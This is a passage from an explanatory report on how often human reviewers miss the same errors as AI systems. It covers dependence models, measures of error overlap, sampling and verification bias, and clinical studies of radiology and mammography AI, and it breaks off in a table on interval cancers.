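Improving the machine reduces only the second term. The first term, the reader's failure rate when the machine's output is correct, is the lowest failure rate the whole system can reach (as long as t(x) is not negative). It is 14% for easy cases and 40% for difficult ones, or 16.6% when weighted by how common each kind is. The system would therefore still miss 166 cancers per 1,000 even if the machine never failed. To miss fewer, readers would have to get better at recognising cancers that the machine has already marked.

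The calculation assumes that readers do not change their behaviour as the machine improves. Strigini and colleagues think this is reasonable for small improvements, because cancers are rare in screening and readers may never notice that the machine is missing fewer of them. But they warn that readers who do notice may become less attentive. If readers then fail more often on cancers that the machine has marked, the floor rises.

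Averages would hide much of this. Across all cases in the example, the machine fails 10.4% of the time and t(x) averages 0.086. Multiplying the two and adding the floor gives a failure rate of 0.175, but the true rate is 0.189. The difference is another covariance, between the machine's failure rate and t(x), which is positive here because the machine fails most often on the cases where its failure matters most.

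The mix of cases also affects a trial's results. Strigini and colleagues imagine a trial where 20% of the cancers are difficult, twice the share in ordinary screening. The system's failure rate in this trial is 0.235, and improving the machine on difficult cases lowers it by 0.037, twice as much as it would in practice. A trial can still be useful if it reports each class separately, because an analyst can then reweight the classes to match ordinary work.

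### Influence or shared difficulty?

Strigini and colleagues warn that a high t(x) does not necessarily measure the machine's influence on the reader, because a class of cases that looks uniform may contain both easier and harder ones. Suppose that 100 difficult cancers consist of 50 faint tumours and 50 clearer ones, and that the reader ignores the machine. The reader misses 90% of the faint tumours and 20% of the clearer ones, whether or not the machine has marked them. The machine misses 40 of the faint tumours and five of the clearer ones.

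| | Machine fails | Reader also fails | Machine succeeds | Reader fails anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint tumours | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Clearer tumours | 5 | 1 | 45 | 9 |
| All | 45 | 37 (82%) | 55 | 18 (33%) |

For the 100 cases together, t(x) is about 0.5, the same as for the difficult cases in Strigini and colleagues' example, but it is zero for the faint tumours and the clearer ones taken separately. If the machine became perfect, the formula for the whole class would predict that the reader would miss only 33 of the 100 cancers, but the reader would still miss 55.

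For this reason, Strigini and colleagues suggest that "coherence index" is a safer name for t(x) than their other name, "importance index". The index measures how closely the reader's successes and failures follow the machine's, but doesn't explain why they do. Classifying the cases more finely might reveal the reason, though they accept that this could require a trial too large to run. Experiments that vary the machine's output on the same case address this question more directly.

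A low t(x) doesn't prove that the machine is harmless either, because t(x) compares readers given good output with readers given bad output, and both groups work with the machine. Readers who distrust the machine and ignore it would have a t(x) of zero on every case, but its marks might still distract them enough that they do worse than they would alone.

### Estimating dependence by judgement

The sequential model needs measured failure rates for every class of cases. Engineers who assess human error in nuclear plants seldom have such data and often rely on the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The technique grew out of work on nuclear weapons at Sandia Laboratories.

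An analyst starts with k, the probability that the second action would fail if it were independent of the first. In review, that is the reviewer's miss rate under independence. The analyst then chooses one of five levels of dependence, the same five grades that appear in Whaley and Kelly's guidance, and a formula converts k into a conditional miss rate:

| Dependence | Formula | If k is 10% | If k is 1% |
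|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% | 15% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

If a reviewer misses 10% of the AI's errors at zero dependence (k = 10%), their catch rate falls from 90% to 85.5% at low dependence, 77.1% at moderate dependence and 45% at high dependence. If the AI gets 1% of cases wrong, high dependence leaves 0.55% of all cases wrong after review, compared with 0.1% under the multiplication rule.

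The formulas work much like the beta-factor model of common-cause failure. Low dependence amounts to assuming that one error in 20 is certain to get past the reviewer, who misses the other 19 at the ordinary rate k. The share of errors certain to get past is one in seven at moderate dependence and one in two at high dependence. A more careful reviewer has a lower k, which reduces misses only among the remaining errors. As the last column shows, a tenfold reduction in k makes a large difference at low dependence but almost none at high dependence.

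To choose a level, the analyst considers how close the two actions are in time and place, how closely their functions are related, and how similar the people are in training, status and responsibility. Swain and Guttmann explain the levels with the example of an income tax return. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it up again in the same order, dependence between the two attempts is high. Adding from the bottom up the second time reduces it to low, but not to zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. If the person waits a day, the two additions are practically independent. Waiting helps much less with an ambiguous instruction on the form, because the same person will probably misread it again, so dependence remains high or complete. Hiring a tax firm does not help if the client supplies false but believable expense records, because the firm has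 no way to detect the error. Dependence in that case is complete.

Swain and Guttmann consider complete dependence between two people on a job unusual, and zero dependence even more unusual. The worked example of hard and easy cases, in which the reviewer missed 66% of the AI's errors, would fall between high and complete on their scale. But because the AI and the reviewer had no contact and no shared training, an analyst could easily have chosen a much lower level of dependence.

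The percentages behind the levels are guesses informed by experience. Swain and Guttmann first placed low, moderate and high dependence about a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way from independence to certain failure. They dropped these values because the step from zero to low dependence was too large, then chose others that produced more believable results and called them interim. Yang and Park (2026) report in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades.

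Yang and Park have begun to replace the guesses with data from students operating a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they estimate the share of cases in which failing the first action guarantees failing the second. Their estimates range from 20% to 100%, all well above the 5% that THERP assumes for low dependence. These estimates are very rough, since each is based on only one or two occasions when both actions failed. They also concern two actions by the same person, so they are weak evidence about how well one person checks another.

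### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals provide some evidence on pairs of people. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* is a good study because observers watched nurses at work, and a reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked then looked for errors. The first nurse nearly always shared information that could influence the second, so the required checks were a form of sequential review, with a nurse in place of the machine.

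If the second nurse caught 90% of the first one's errors, double-checking would cut the odds of an error by at least 90%. In this study, even the favourable end of the confidence interval for required double checks is a reduction of only 35%. The comparison is limited because only 231 of the 3,563 doses that required a double check had none or an incomplete one, and nurses may have skipped the check when a dose seemed simple. A check also cannot prevent a mistake that a nurse makes after it. Still, the result is far from what a hospital would expect from the multiplication rule. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

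Voluntary checks gave a more encouraging result. Another 1,577 doses did not require a second nurse, but nurses chose to involve one for 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these 416 doses (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95), and the errors were potentially less serious. A check may well be more thoughtful when a nurse asks for it because something worries them than when a rule requires it. But careful nurses may also be more likely to ask, in which case the check itself explains less of the difference.

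Random assignment avoids that problem. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that double checks detected more errors than single checks in a simulated patient-care scenario. The benefit on real wards is less clear. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cite an earlier review that found only three good-quality studies, just one of which linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors. They also describe how one nurse's presence can weaken the other's check. Each may leave the responsibility to the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a dose that a senior colleague has prepared.

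## How is the overlap between human and AI errors measured?

An analyst who uses THERP has to guess how strongly two checks depend on each other, but with the right data, they can count the shared errors instead. Suppose an AI and a person judge the same 10,000 cases, and the person does a blind reading, without seeing the AI's answers. The AI gets 100 cases wrong, and the person gets 1,000 wrong, including 40 that the AI also got wrong.

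| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 8,940 | 960 | 9,900 |
| AI wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Researchers summarise tables like this in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same 40 joint errors.

### Five measures

The table below lists five common measures. For the same human and AI error rates, it shows the value each measure would take if the errors were independent and if they overlapped completely.

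| Measure | In this table | Independence | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional miss rate | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Observed ÷ expected joint errors | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Phi | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.06 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Cases where only the person is right | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0% |

The conditional miss rate, here 40 of the AI's 100 errors, is the most relevant measure for review, although a blind reading only approximates it. The rate also doesn't show why the person misses those cases. Someone who fails on 40% of all cases, with errors unrelated to the AI's, would have the same rate.

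Comparing the number of joint errors with the number expected by chance distinguishes these two situations. If the errors were independent, we would expect 10 joint errors, and the table contains four times as many. But this ratio doesn't show what share of the AI's errors the person misses. A person who fails on 2% of cases and has a ratio of 4 misses 8% of the AI's errors. For a person who fails on half of all cases, the ratio cannot exceed 2, even if they miss every error the AI makes.

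Subtracting instead of dividing gives the error overlap, which is 30 joint errors, or 0.3% of all cases. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call this share the excess joint error. It is a covariance, and if the AI and the person fail independently on each individual case, it equals the covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula. Phi rescales it. With a for the AI's error rate and h for the person's,

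phi = [P(both wrong) − a × h] / √(a(1 − a) × h(1 − h)) = 0.003 / 0.030 = 0.10

Cohen's kappa starts from agreement. The AI and the person are both right or both wrong on 8,980 cases, or 89.8%, and independence would produce 89.2%. Kappa is the gain over chance as a share of the largest gain possible:

kappa = (0.898 − 0.892) / (1 − 0.892) = 0.06

The share of cases where only the person is right shows how much a person could add. Shi and colleagues call this share the opportunity and the share where only the AI is right the risk. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have a lower error rate than the better one by whichever share is smaller, here 0.6 percentage points. Nobody always knows this, and the measure doesn't show how hard the choice is. The AI and the person disagree on at least 1,020 cases in this table, and the person is right in only 60 of them. A manager who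 always sided with the person would make 1,000 errors instead of 100.

### Phi when errors are rare

Phi is an ordinary correlation coefficient, so most readers will take a value of 0.1 to mean a weak relationship. Its meaning for review depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. The conditional miss rate is P(both wrong) divided by a, and rearranging the definition of phi gives

conditional miss rate = h + phi × √(h(1 − h)(1 − a) / a)

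The last term grows as AI errors become rarer, because a is in the denominator. If the AI errs on 1% of cases and the person on 10%, the square root is about 3, so a phi of 0.1 raises the miss rate by 30 percentage points, to 40%. The next table keeps the person's error rate at 10% and varies the AI's.

| AI's error rate | Miss rate if phi is 0.05 | Miss rate if phi is 0.1 | Highest possible phi |
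|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5% | 19% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 16.5% | 23% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 25% | 40% | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 57% | impossible | 0.09 |

One entry is impossible because phi has a ceiling, which it reaches at complete overlap. If the AI errs less often than the person, setting the miss rate to 100% in the formula gives that ceiling:

highest phi = √(a(1 − h) / (h(1 − a)))

At an AI error rate of 0.1%, a phi of 0.09 therefore means that the reviewer catches almost nothing. (The table is not a forecast of what happens as an AI improves, since phi need not stay the same.)

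*Measuring Dependence between Events* (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024) explains that phi has a ceiling because it measures how close two events are to being the same event. Phi reaches 1 only if the two events always happen together, which requires them to be equally common. The paper argues that nobody should use phi to measure dependence. One of its examples is a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 2 of 199 vaccinated patients (1%) died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients (12%), but phi between vaccination and recovery is only 0.23.

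They recommend two little-used alternatives, Yule's Q and Cole's C. To calculate Q, multiply the counts in the two cells where both events occur or neither does, subtract the product of the other two counts, and divide the result by the sum of the two products. Cole's C divides the excess joint probability by the largest excess that the two separate rates allow. Both measures range from −1 to 1 whatever the rates are. For the smallpox data, Q is 0.86 and C is 0.83.

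Cole's C is particularly convenient for review. If the AI errs no more often than the person and their errors overlap, then

conditional miss rate = h + C × (1 − h)

This is the same as assuming that the person is certain to miss a share C of the AI's errors and misses the rest at their usual rate. THERP's levels of dependence have this form, with a C of 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. In the table of 10,000 cases, C is 30/90, or 1/3, which lies between moderate and high.

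The choice of measure can even change which of two studies seems to have more overlap. Shi and colleagues compared people with Anthropic's Sonnet model on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's answer is deceptive or its plan unsafe. They chose difficult material on purpose and took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions and only Sonnet on 15.5%, and both were wrong on 22.0%. These shares are enough to calculate every measure:

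| | Invented table | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 1% | 34.7% |
| People's error rate | 10% | 37.5% |
| Conditional miss rate | 40% | 63% |
| Observed ÷ expected joint errors | 4 | 1.7 |
| Phi | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Cole's C | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Yule's Q | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The overlap on the safety questions is almost four times as strong as in the invented table when measured by phi, less than half as strong by the ratio, and about the same by Yule's Q. Publishing all four cells is more useful than publishing any one of these numbers, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

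### Error consistency

Kappa is now a standard tool for comparing people with machines. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it to test whether people and image-recognition programs fail on the same pictures, and named the result error consistency. The measure is meant to exclude agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent checkers who are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% even though their errors are unrelated.

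The correction doesn't make kappa independent of accuracy. *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) shows that kappa is phi multiplied by a factor that depends on the two error rates, so kappa has a ceiling too. In the table of 10,000 cases, the ceiling is 0.17. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that kappa is zero whenever one party makes no mistakes and the other makes some. When both parties have the same error rate, they interpret kappa as the share of cases on which one party in effect copied the other. When the error rates differ, a low kappa may reflect only the difference in accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that such differences account for at least part of the low consistency that Geirhos and colleagues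 reported between people and programs.

Klein and colleagues advise researchers to collect at least 1,000 answers from each party and to aim for an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. This advice suits studies of how people and machines see, but it is awkward for studies of review. Researchers would have to select unusually hard cases to bring an AI that is right 99% of the time down to 75%, and the overlap in errors on those cases may be quite different from the overlap in ordinary work.

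### The same wrong answer

None of the measures described so far distinguishes identical wrong answers from different ones, as Knight and Leveson's critics wanted to do. Two wrong answers always match on a yes/no question, but on other questions they may differ, which at least reveals a disagreement. If the AI and a paralegal both misread a contract's date in the same way, however, their matching answers look like confirmation.

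Studies of AI models often measure error overlap directly by taking the questions that two models both get wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. With three wrong options, random guessing would produce a match a third of the time, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Two models can easily exceed that rate because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

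*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a version of kappa that counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. If two independent models are each right on 90% of four-option questions, they are expected to give the same right answer on 81% of questions and the same wrong answer on a third of 1%. CAPA can also use the probabilities a model assigns to each option, so two models that lean 51 to 49 in opposite directions count as nearly alike. People rarely give probabilities, but CAPA also works if the analyst assigns a probability of 1 to the chosen answer.

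CAPA combines agreement on right answers with agreement on wrong ones, so it does not give the conditional miss rate. For review, it would be simpler to split joint errors into those where the human and the AI give the same wrong answer and those where their wrong answers differ.

Mistakes in recording or combining answers can also look like findings. On one set of true/false questions, the software that Shi and colleagues used to read answers initially discarded "1. TRUE" because it accepted only the format "1: TRUE". It lost about a quarter of the answers from people working without AI help, and almost none from a group whose screen limited what they could type. In another set, the people without help at first seemed stronger than they were because their group answer combined about seven raters per question, compared with about three in the other groups. Shi and colleagues corrected both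 problems, but a committee of three may still have a lower conditional miss rate than any of its members.

### How many cases are enough?

Only the cases that the AI gets wrong contain any information about the catch rate. The usual formula for estimating a proportion p to within a margin E, with 95% confidence, is

number of AI errors needed = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

The required number of AI errors is largest when p is 50%. For a margin of 10 percentage points, it is then 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96. Dividing this by the AI's error rate gives the total number of cases needed, which is about 9,600 if the AI errs on 1% of them and about 96,000 if it errs on 0.1%. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* similarly divides by the prevalence of a disease when estimating how often a test detects the disease.

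It is easy to forget to divide by prevalence. *Diagnostic accuracy of limited gastric biopsy strategies for detecting premalignant gastric lesions* had a planned sample of 278 patients because the formula was applied to all patients instead of those with lesions, a mistake that was noticed during revision of the paper. The study needed 196 patients with lesions, or about 784 in total. It had 74 with lesions, so its estimate was accurate to about 8 percentage points instead of the planned 5.

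An AI that is wrong 1% of the time would make only about ten errors in the 1,000 answers that Klein and colleagues recommend. If the reviewer caught six of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from 26% to 88%, which is too wide to give a precise estimate of the overlap. The result would still be good evidence against independence, because a reviewer who misses 10% of errors independently of the AI would miss four or more out of ten only about 1.3% of the time.

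Researchers can reduce the number of cases to review by showing reviewers every known AI error but only some of the cases the AI got right. However, someone has to find those errors first, and errors will be much more common in the study than in ordinary work, which may affect how carefully reviewers look.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals audit the errors of clinicians and language models on the same cases, and acknowledges that they would have to repeat this after every change to the model. This will be hardest where vendors update the model often. A clinic that sees 50 suitable cases a day would need more than six months to collect 9,600, and may well be using a different model by then. According to the paper, no current reporting standard for clinical AI is known to require measuring overlap on the same cases.

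### Errors that nobody flags

Establishing the truth for 9,600 cases is expensive, so researchers often do it only where there is some sign of trouble. Suppose that auditors of the original 10,000 cases examine only those on which the AI and the person disagree, and record the rest as correct. If the two gave the same wrong answer in all 40 joint errors, those 40 cases move to the "both right" cell:

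| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 8,980 | 960 | 9,940 |
| AI wrong | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 9,040 | 960 | 10,000 |

The catch rate now appears to be 100%, but it is really 60%. Phi is slightly negative, so the person and the AI seem to complement each other a little better than chance.

This gap in the data is common. For example, in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) counted 3,517 of 3,902 head scans as free of bleeding because two radiologists and three AI programs had all called them negative. They acknowledge that all five could have missed subtle bleeds.

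Medical statisticians call the general problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 people, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people with biopsies, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if those 40 people are typical of everyone with a normal scan, about 50 of the 400 have cancer, and the scan finds only about 57% of all cancers. That correction depends on only five false negatives, and the paper concludes that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

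Some questions can be answered without the missing cell. Coibion et al. (1994), in *Is there a role for cervicography in the detection of premalignant lesions*, took no biopsies from women whose screening tests were negative. They could still calculate how many lesions one test found relative to another, but not how many either test missed. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* reported absolute detection rates by assuming that women who were negative on three different tests had almost no chance of disease. This assumption is reasonable if the tests fail on different women, but if they tend to fail on the same women, it leaves those cases uncounted.

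The direct remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that nobody questioned. The example has 8,980 of these, including the 40 joint errors, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain four or five joint errors. If it contained four, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of joint errors would be about 10 to 90. That is imprecise, but it would show that the catch rate is below 100%.

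### Faulty reference answers

Checking every case does not correct for wrong reference answers, which people usually write. If those people misread the same cases as the reviewer, the reference answers repeat the reviewer's mistakes. The study then records an AI error that the reviewer caught when the AI was actually right, and no error when the AI made the same mistake as the reviewer. Both errors in the record make the overlap look smaller than it is.

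When the AI and the person are both right but the reference answer is wrong, their answers can be counted as a joint error. In the table of 10,000 cases, 20 such reference answers would also raise the AI's apparent errors from 100 to 120 and the apparent joint errors from 40 to 60. Mistakes in 0.2% of the reference answers would therefore raise the conditional miss rate from 40% to 50%.

Errors in the reference answers tend to surface on questions that nearly everyone seems to get wrong in the same way. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 language models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and it was marked wrong. In six of these, the reference answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. According to the paper, such questions are exceptional and most reference answers are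 sound.

The less often an AI errs, the more accurate the reference answers used to identify its errors must be. Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets in which at least 90% of the reference answers were correct, which may be good enough for models that fail on a third of the questions. But if an AI errs on 1% of cases, a dataset that meets this threshold could contain ten wrong reference answers for every AI error.

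### Estimating the errors that everyone missed

There is an old method for estimating how many errors two people have both missed, without anyone checking the whole text again. Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, credits it to a 1976 article by the mathematician George Pólya. One proofreader finds m errors, another finds n, and c of these are the same. If they work independently, the share of the second proofreader's errors that the first also found, c/n, should be close to the share of all errors that the first found. It follows that

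total errors ≈ m × n / c

errors missed by both ≈ (m − c)(n − c) / c

Ecologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch and see how many of the next catch are already marked.

The method fails badly when some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a document contains 100 errors. Two reviewers each have a 90% chance of finding any of the 50 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 50 hard ones. They do not communicate, and on any given error they succeed or fail independently. On average, the result is:

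| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer finds | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Second reviewer finds | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Both find | 40.5 | 0.5 | 41 |
| At least one finds | 49.5 | 9.5 | 59 |
| Neither finds | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 |

The reviewers have found 59 errors and missed 41. Pólya's formula estimates the total as 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61, which implies that they missed only about two. The reviewers mostly found the same errors because those were the easy ones, but under the formula a large overlap implies that few errors are left. This is the same result that Eckhardt and Lee obtained for programs.

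The two reviewers could not detect the mistake from their results alone. A document with 61 equally difficult errors, each of which a reviewer has an 82% chance of finding, would produce the same three counts of 50, 50 and 41. A third reviewer with the same abilities could help distinguish the two documents, because on average they would find four or five new errors in the first and one or two in the second. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, which reviews attempts to count cases of disease from overlapping records, notes that testing whether sources are dependent always requires at least one additional source. It gives strong reason to suspect dependence in the French records, because the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the same people who report it to the other registers. This kind of dependence makes the estimated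 total too low.

Statisticians have developed versions of the method for errors that are not equally easy to find. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes four types of model for estimating the number of bugs in software, based on whether bugs differ in difficulty and testers differ in ability. These models need more data. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for software inspections at four inspectors, more than most organisations would assign to check an AI's output. The models also do not entirely remove the problem. *Reliability of Different Mark-Recapture Methods for Population Size Estimation* tested several against animal populations of roughly known size. It notes that models which allow for unequal chances of capture usually do better, but all but one method underestimated the population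 in the first two periods of its test.

People who design AI workflows still use the simple calculation, which assumes that errors are independent. *Context Engineering* (2026), which describes a method for structured work with AI tools, calculates that two independent tools that each detect 55% of defects will together detect 79.8%. If both tools detected the same defects, the combined rate would be only 55%. The paper also reports that its review passes converged, and describes this as consistent with two or three passes catching nearly all defects. But later passes will also find little if the remaining defects are hard for every reviewer to detect.

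## How often do clinicians and medical AI miss the same cases?

Medicine is well suited to counting shared errors, because a biopsy, a second scan or the later course of an illness often shows whether a diagnosis was right. In several recent studies, clinicians and AI systems judged the same patients without seeing each other's answers. Most of these studies focused on missed disease, so a case here is usually a patient who had the condition, and an error is a failure to find it. Clinicians' miss rate tended to be higher among the cases the AI had missed than among all cases, often two or three times as high. A few small studies found little or no overlap.

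### Bleeding in the brain

The head-scan study by Järlevi and colleagues comes close to comparing two blind readings. At a Stockholm emergency hospital, on-call radiologists, most of them trainees, read the scans of 3,902 patients between August and December 2022. Three companies later ran their products on the same scans, and neither side saw the other's results. A radiologist, with a neuroradiologist's help on uncertain cases, then reviewed every scan that any person or product had marked as positive or doubtful, and confirmed bleeding in 176.

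The table compares the on-call radiologists with Aidoc, the most accurate product, and with product B, whose maker asked to remain anonymous. It omits the third product because the paper gives two different counts of the cases that both it and the radiologists missed.

| | Aidoc | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages the AI missed | 17 | 64 |
| Haemorrhages the radiologists missed | 24 | 24 |
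| Both missed | 7 | 21 |
| Joint misses expected under independence | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| Radiologists' miss rate, all haemorrhages | 14% | 14% |
| Radiologists' miss rate when the AI missed | 41% | 33% |
| Radiologists' miss rate when the AI succeeded | 11% | 3% |

Seventeen scans are too few to estimate the rate for Aidoc precisely (95% confidence interval, 18% to 67%). But if the errors were independent, seven or more joint misses would occur less than 1% of the time.

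Product B has the lower conditional miss rate, yet its errors overlap much more with the radiologists'. It missed 64 haemorrhages and they missed 24, so its rate could not have exceeded 38% even if it had missed every haemorrhage they did. Cole's C, which adjusts for this ceiling, is 0.80 for product B and 0.32 for Aidoc. Product B found 64% of all haemorrhages but would have been nearly useless as a check on these radiologists, because it found only three of the 24 they missed. Aidoc found 90% of all haemorrhages and 71% of those the radiologists missed.

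Järlevi and colleagues emphasise the benefit of pairing people with AI, and write that their errors often do not overlap. Aidoc caught 17 of the 24 haemorrhages that the radiologists missed. If the radiologists had accepted every correct flag from Aidoc and rejected every false one, they would have missed only the other seven, or 4.0% of all haemorrhages. That is far below the 14% they missed alone, but three times the 1.3% expected if their errors and Aidoc's were independent.

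Most of the bleeds that people missed were very small, shallow collections of blood over the surface of the brain. If these are also hard for the products to detect, that would explain some of the overlap.

A fully qualified radiologist read each scan again within a few days and missed eight haemorrhages, all of which the on-call radiologist had also missed. This second reading came after the on-call report and may not have been blind to it. The qualified radiologists missed two of the 17 haemorrhages that Aidoc missed (12%) and five of the 64 that product B missed (8%), compared with 5% of all haemorrhages.

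These figures exclude bleeding that everyone missed. Including ten such haemorrhages would raise the share of Aidoc's misses that the on-call radiologists also missed from 41% to 63%.

### Fractures and tumour stages

The result can depend on whether uncertain readings count as misses. *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* (Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) examined X-rays of 197 hips in which the bone had cracked but barely moved. In their routine reports, radiologists missed 15 of the fractures and were unsure about 22. An AI product missed two and classed six as uncertain.

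The radiologists also missed both of the fractures that the AI missed, which would happen by chance about once in 180 times. But they confidently identified all six fractures about which the AI was unsure. If a doubtful reading counts as a failure, the radiologists failed on two of the AI's eight failures (25%), compared with 19% of all fractures, which is not a clear sign of overlap.

Salzmann and colleagues call the AI and the radiologists complementary, which is fair for the radiologists' misses, since the AI found 13 of those 15 fractures. Salzmann and colleagues also point out that no fracture left both the AI and the radiologists in doubt. But with six doubtful readings from one and 22 from the other, we would expect less than one shared case even if their doubts were independent.

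In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* (2026), a radiologist and an AI staged 46 rectal cancers by estimating from scans how far each had spread through the bowel wall. The radiologist was wrong on eight and the AI on nine. Both were right on 33, so both were wrong on four, compared with the 1.6 expected if their errors were independent. The radiologist was therefore wrong on 44% of the cases the AI got wrong, compared with 17% of all cases. In two of the four shared errors, they gave the same wrong stage, so comparing their answers would have revealed only the other two.

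A larger study found that an AI was wrong more often on scans that radiologists disagreed on. In *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application*, Sung, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested software that looks for broken necks on 328 CT scans. Two experienced radiologists labelled each scan separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 25 scans the first two had disagreed on (40%) and on 19 of the other 303 (6%).

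This suggests that the AI and the radiologists found some of the same scans difficult. We can't tell from this how often all three were wrong, because any label both radiologists agreed on became the reference answer. The AI still did slightly better on the 25 disputed scans, getting 15 right against the radiologists' 12 and 13.

### Breast cancers that screening did not find

Breast screening provides much larger numbers. BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram every two years, and two radiologists read each one independently. Cancers diagnosed after a negative screening but before the next one is due, called interval cancers, are the main record of what the radiologists did not detect.

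Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran an AI system on mammograms from 2004 to 2021. The radiologists had worked without it. If we treat the tenth of examinations with the highest AI scores as flagged, the cancers divide as follows:

| | Radiologists detected | Interval cancers | Total |
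|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 5,546 | 692 | 6,238 |
| AI did not flag | 431 | 1,120 | 1,551 |
| Total | 5,977 | 1,812 | 7,789 |

The AI flagged 93% of the cancers that the radiologists detected but only 38% of the interval cancers, which the radiologists did not detect. The radiologists failed to detect 23% of all these cancers but 72% of those that the AI did not flag. If their misses were independent, the AI and the radiologists would have missed about 361 of the same cancers, but they missed 1,120 of the same cancers.

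The conditional miss rate depends on the AI's cut-off. If the AI flags only the top 1% of examinations, it leaves out many cancers that radiologists find easily, and the radiologists missed 43% of all the cancers it leaves out. If it flags the top half, it leaves out only 363 cancers, and the radiologists missed 94% of those.

*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* (2024) shows a similar pattern in the same programme. An AI gave its highest score to about a tenth of 99,489 examinations, which included 90% of the cancers that radiologists had detected and 45% of the interval cancers. Radiologists missed 60% of the cancers to which the AI did not give its highest score, compared with 22% of all cancers.

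The joint misses may also include more of the dangerous cancers. In Hovda and colleagues' data, triple-negative tumours, an aggressive type, made up 19% of the invasive interval cancers among the 70% of examinations that looked least suspicious to the AI. Among the 3% that looked most suspicious, they made up 7%. (These percentages exclude tumours of unknown type.)

Even so, each side found cancers that the other missed. The AI placed 344 interval cancers in its most suspicious 3%, and both radiologists had rated 226 of these as completely normal. Radiologists detected 107 cancers that the AI placed in its least suspicious 70%, and both radiologists had independently rated 12 of these as suspicious.

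### How many interval cancers were visible?

Calling an interval cancer a miss may be unfair, because some of these tumours were too small to see at screening or had not yet formed. Neither human readers nor AI could have found them, but they still count as joint misses in the Norwegian table.

Several teams have gone back to the original mammograms to see what was there. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewed 46 interval cancers from a Norwegian trial of tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin image slices. Three radiologists, who knew where each cancer had later appeared, sorted the cases by what they could see, without looking at the AI's marks:

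| What the screening images showed | Cancers | AI marked the right place |
|---|---|---|
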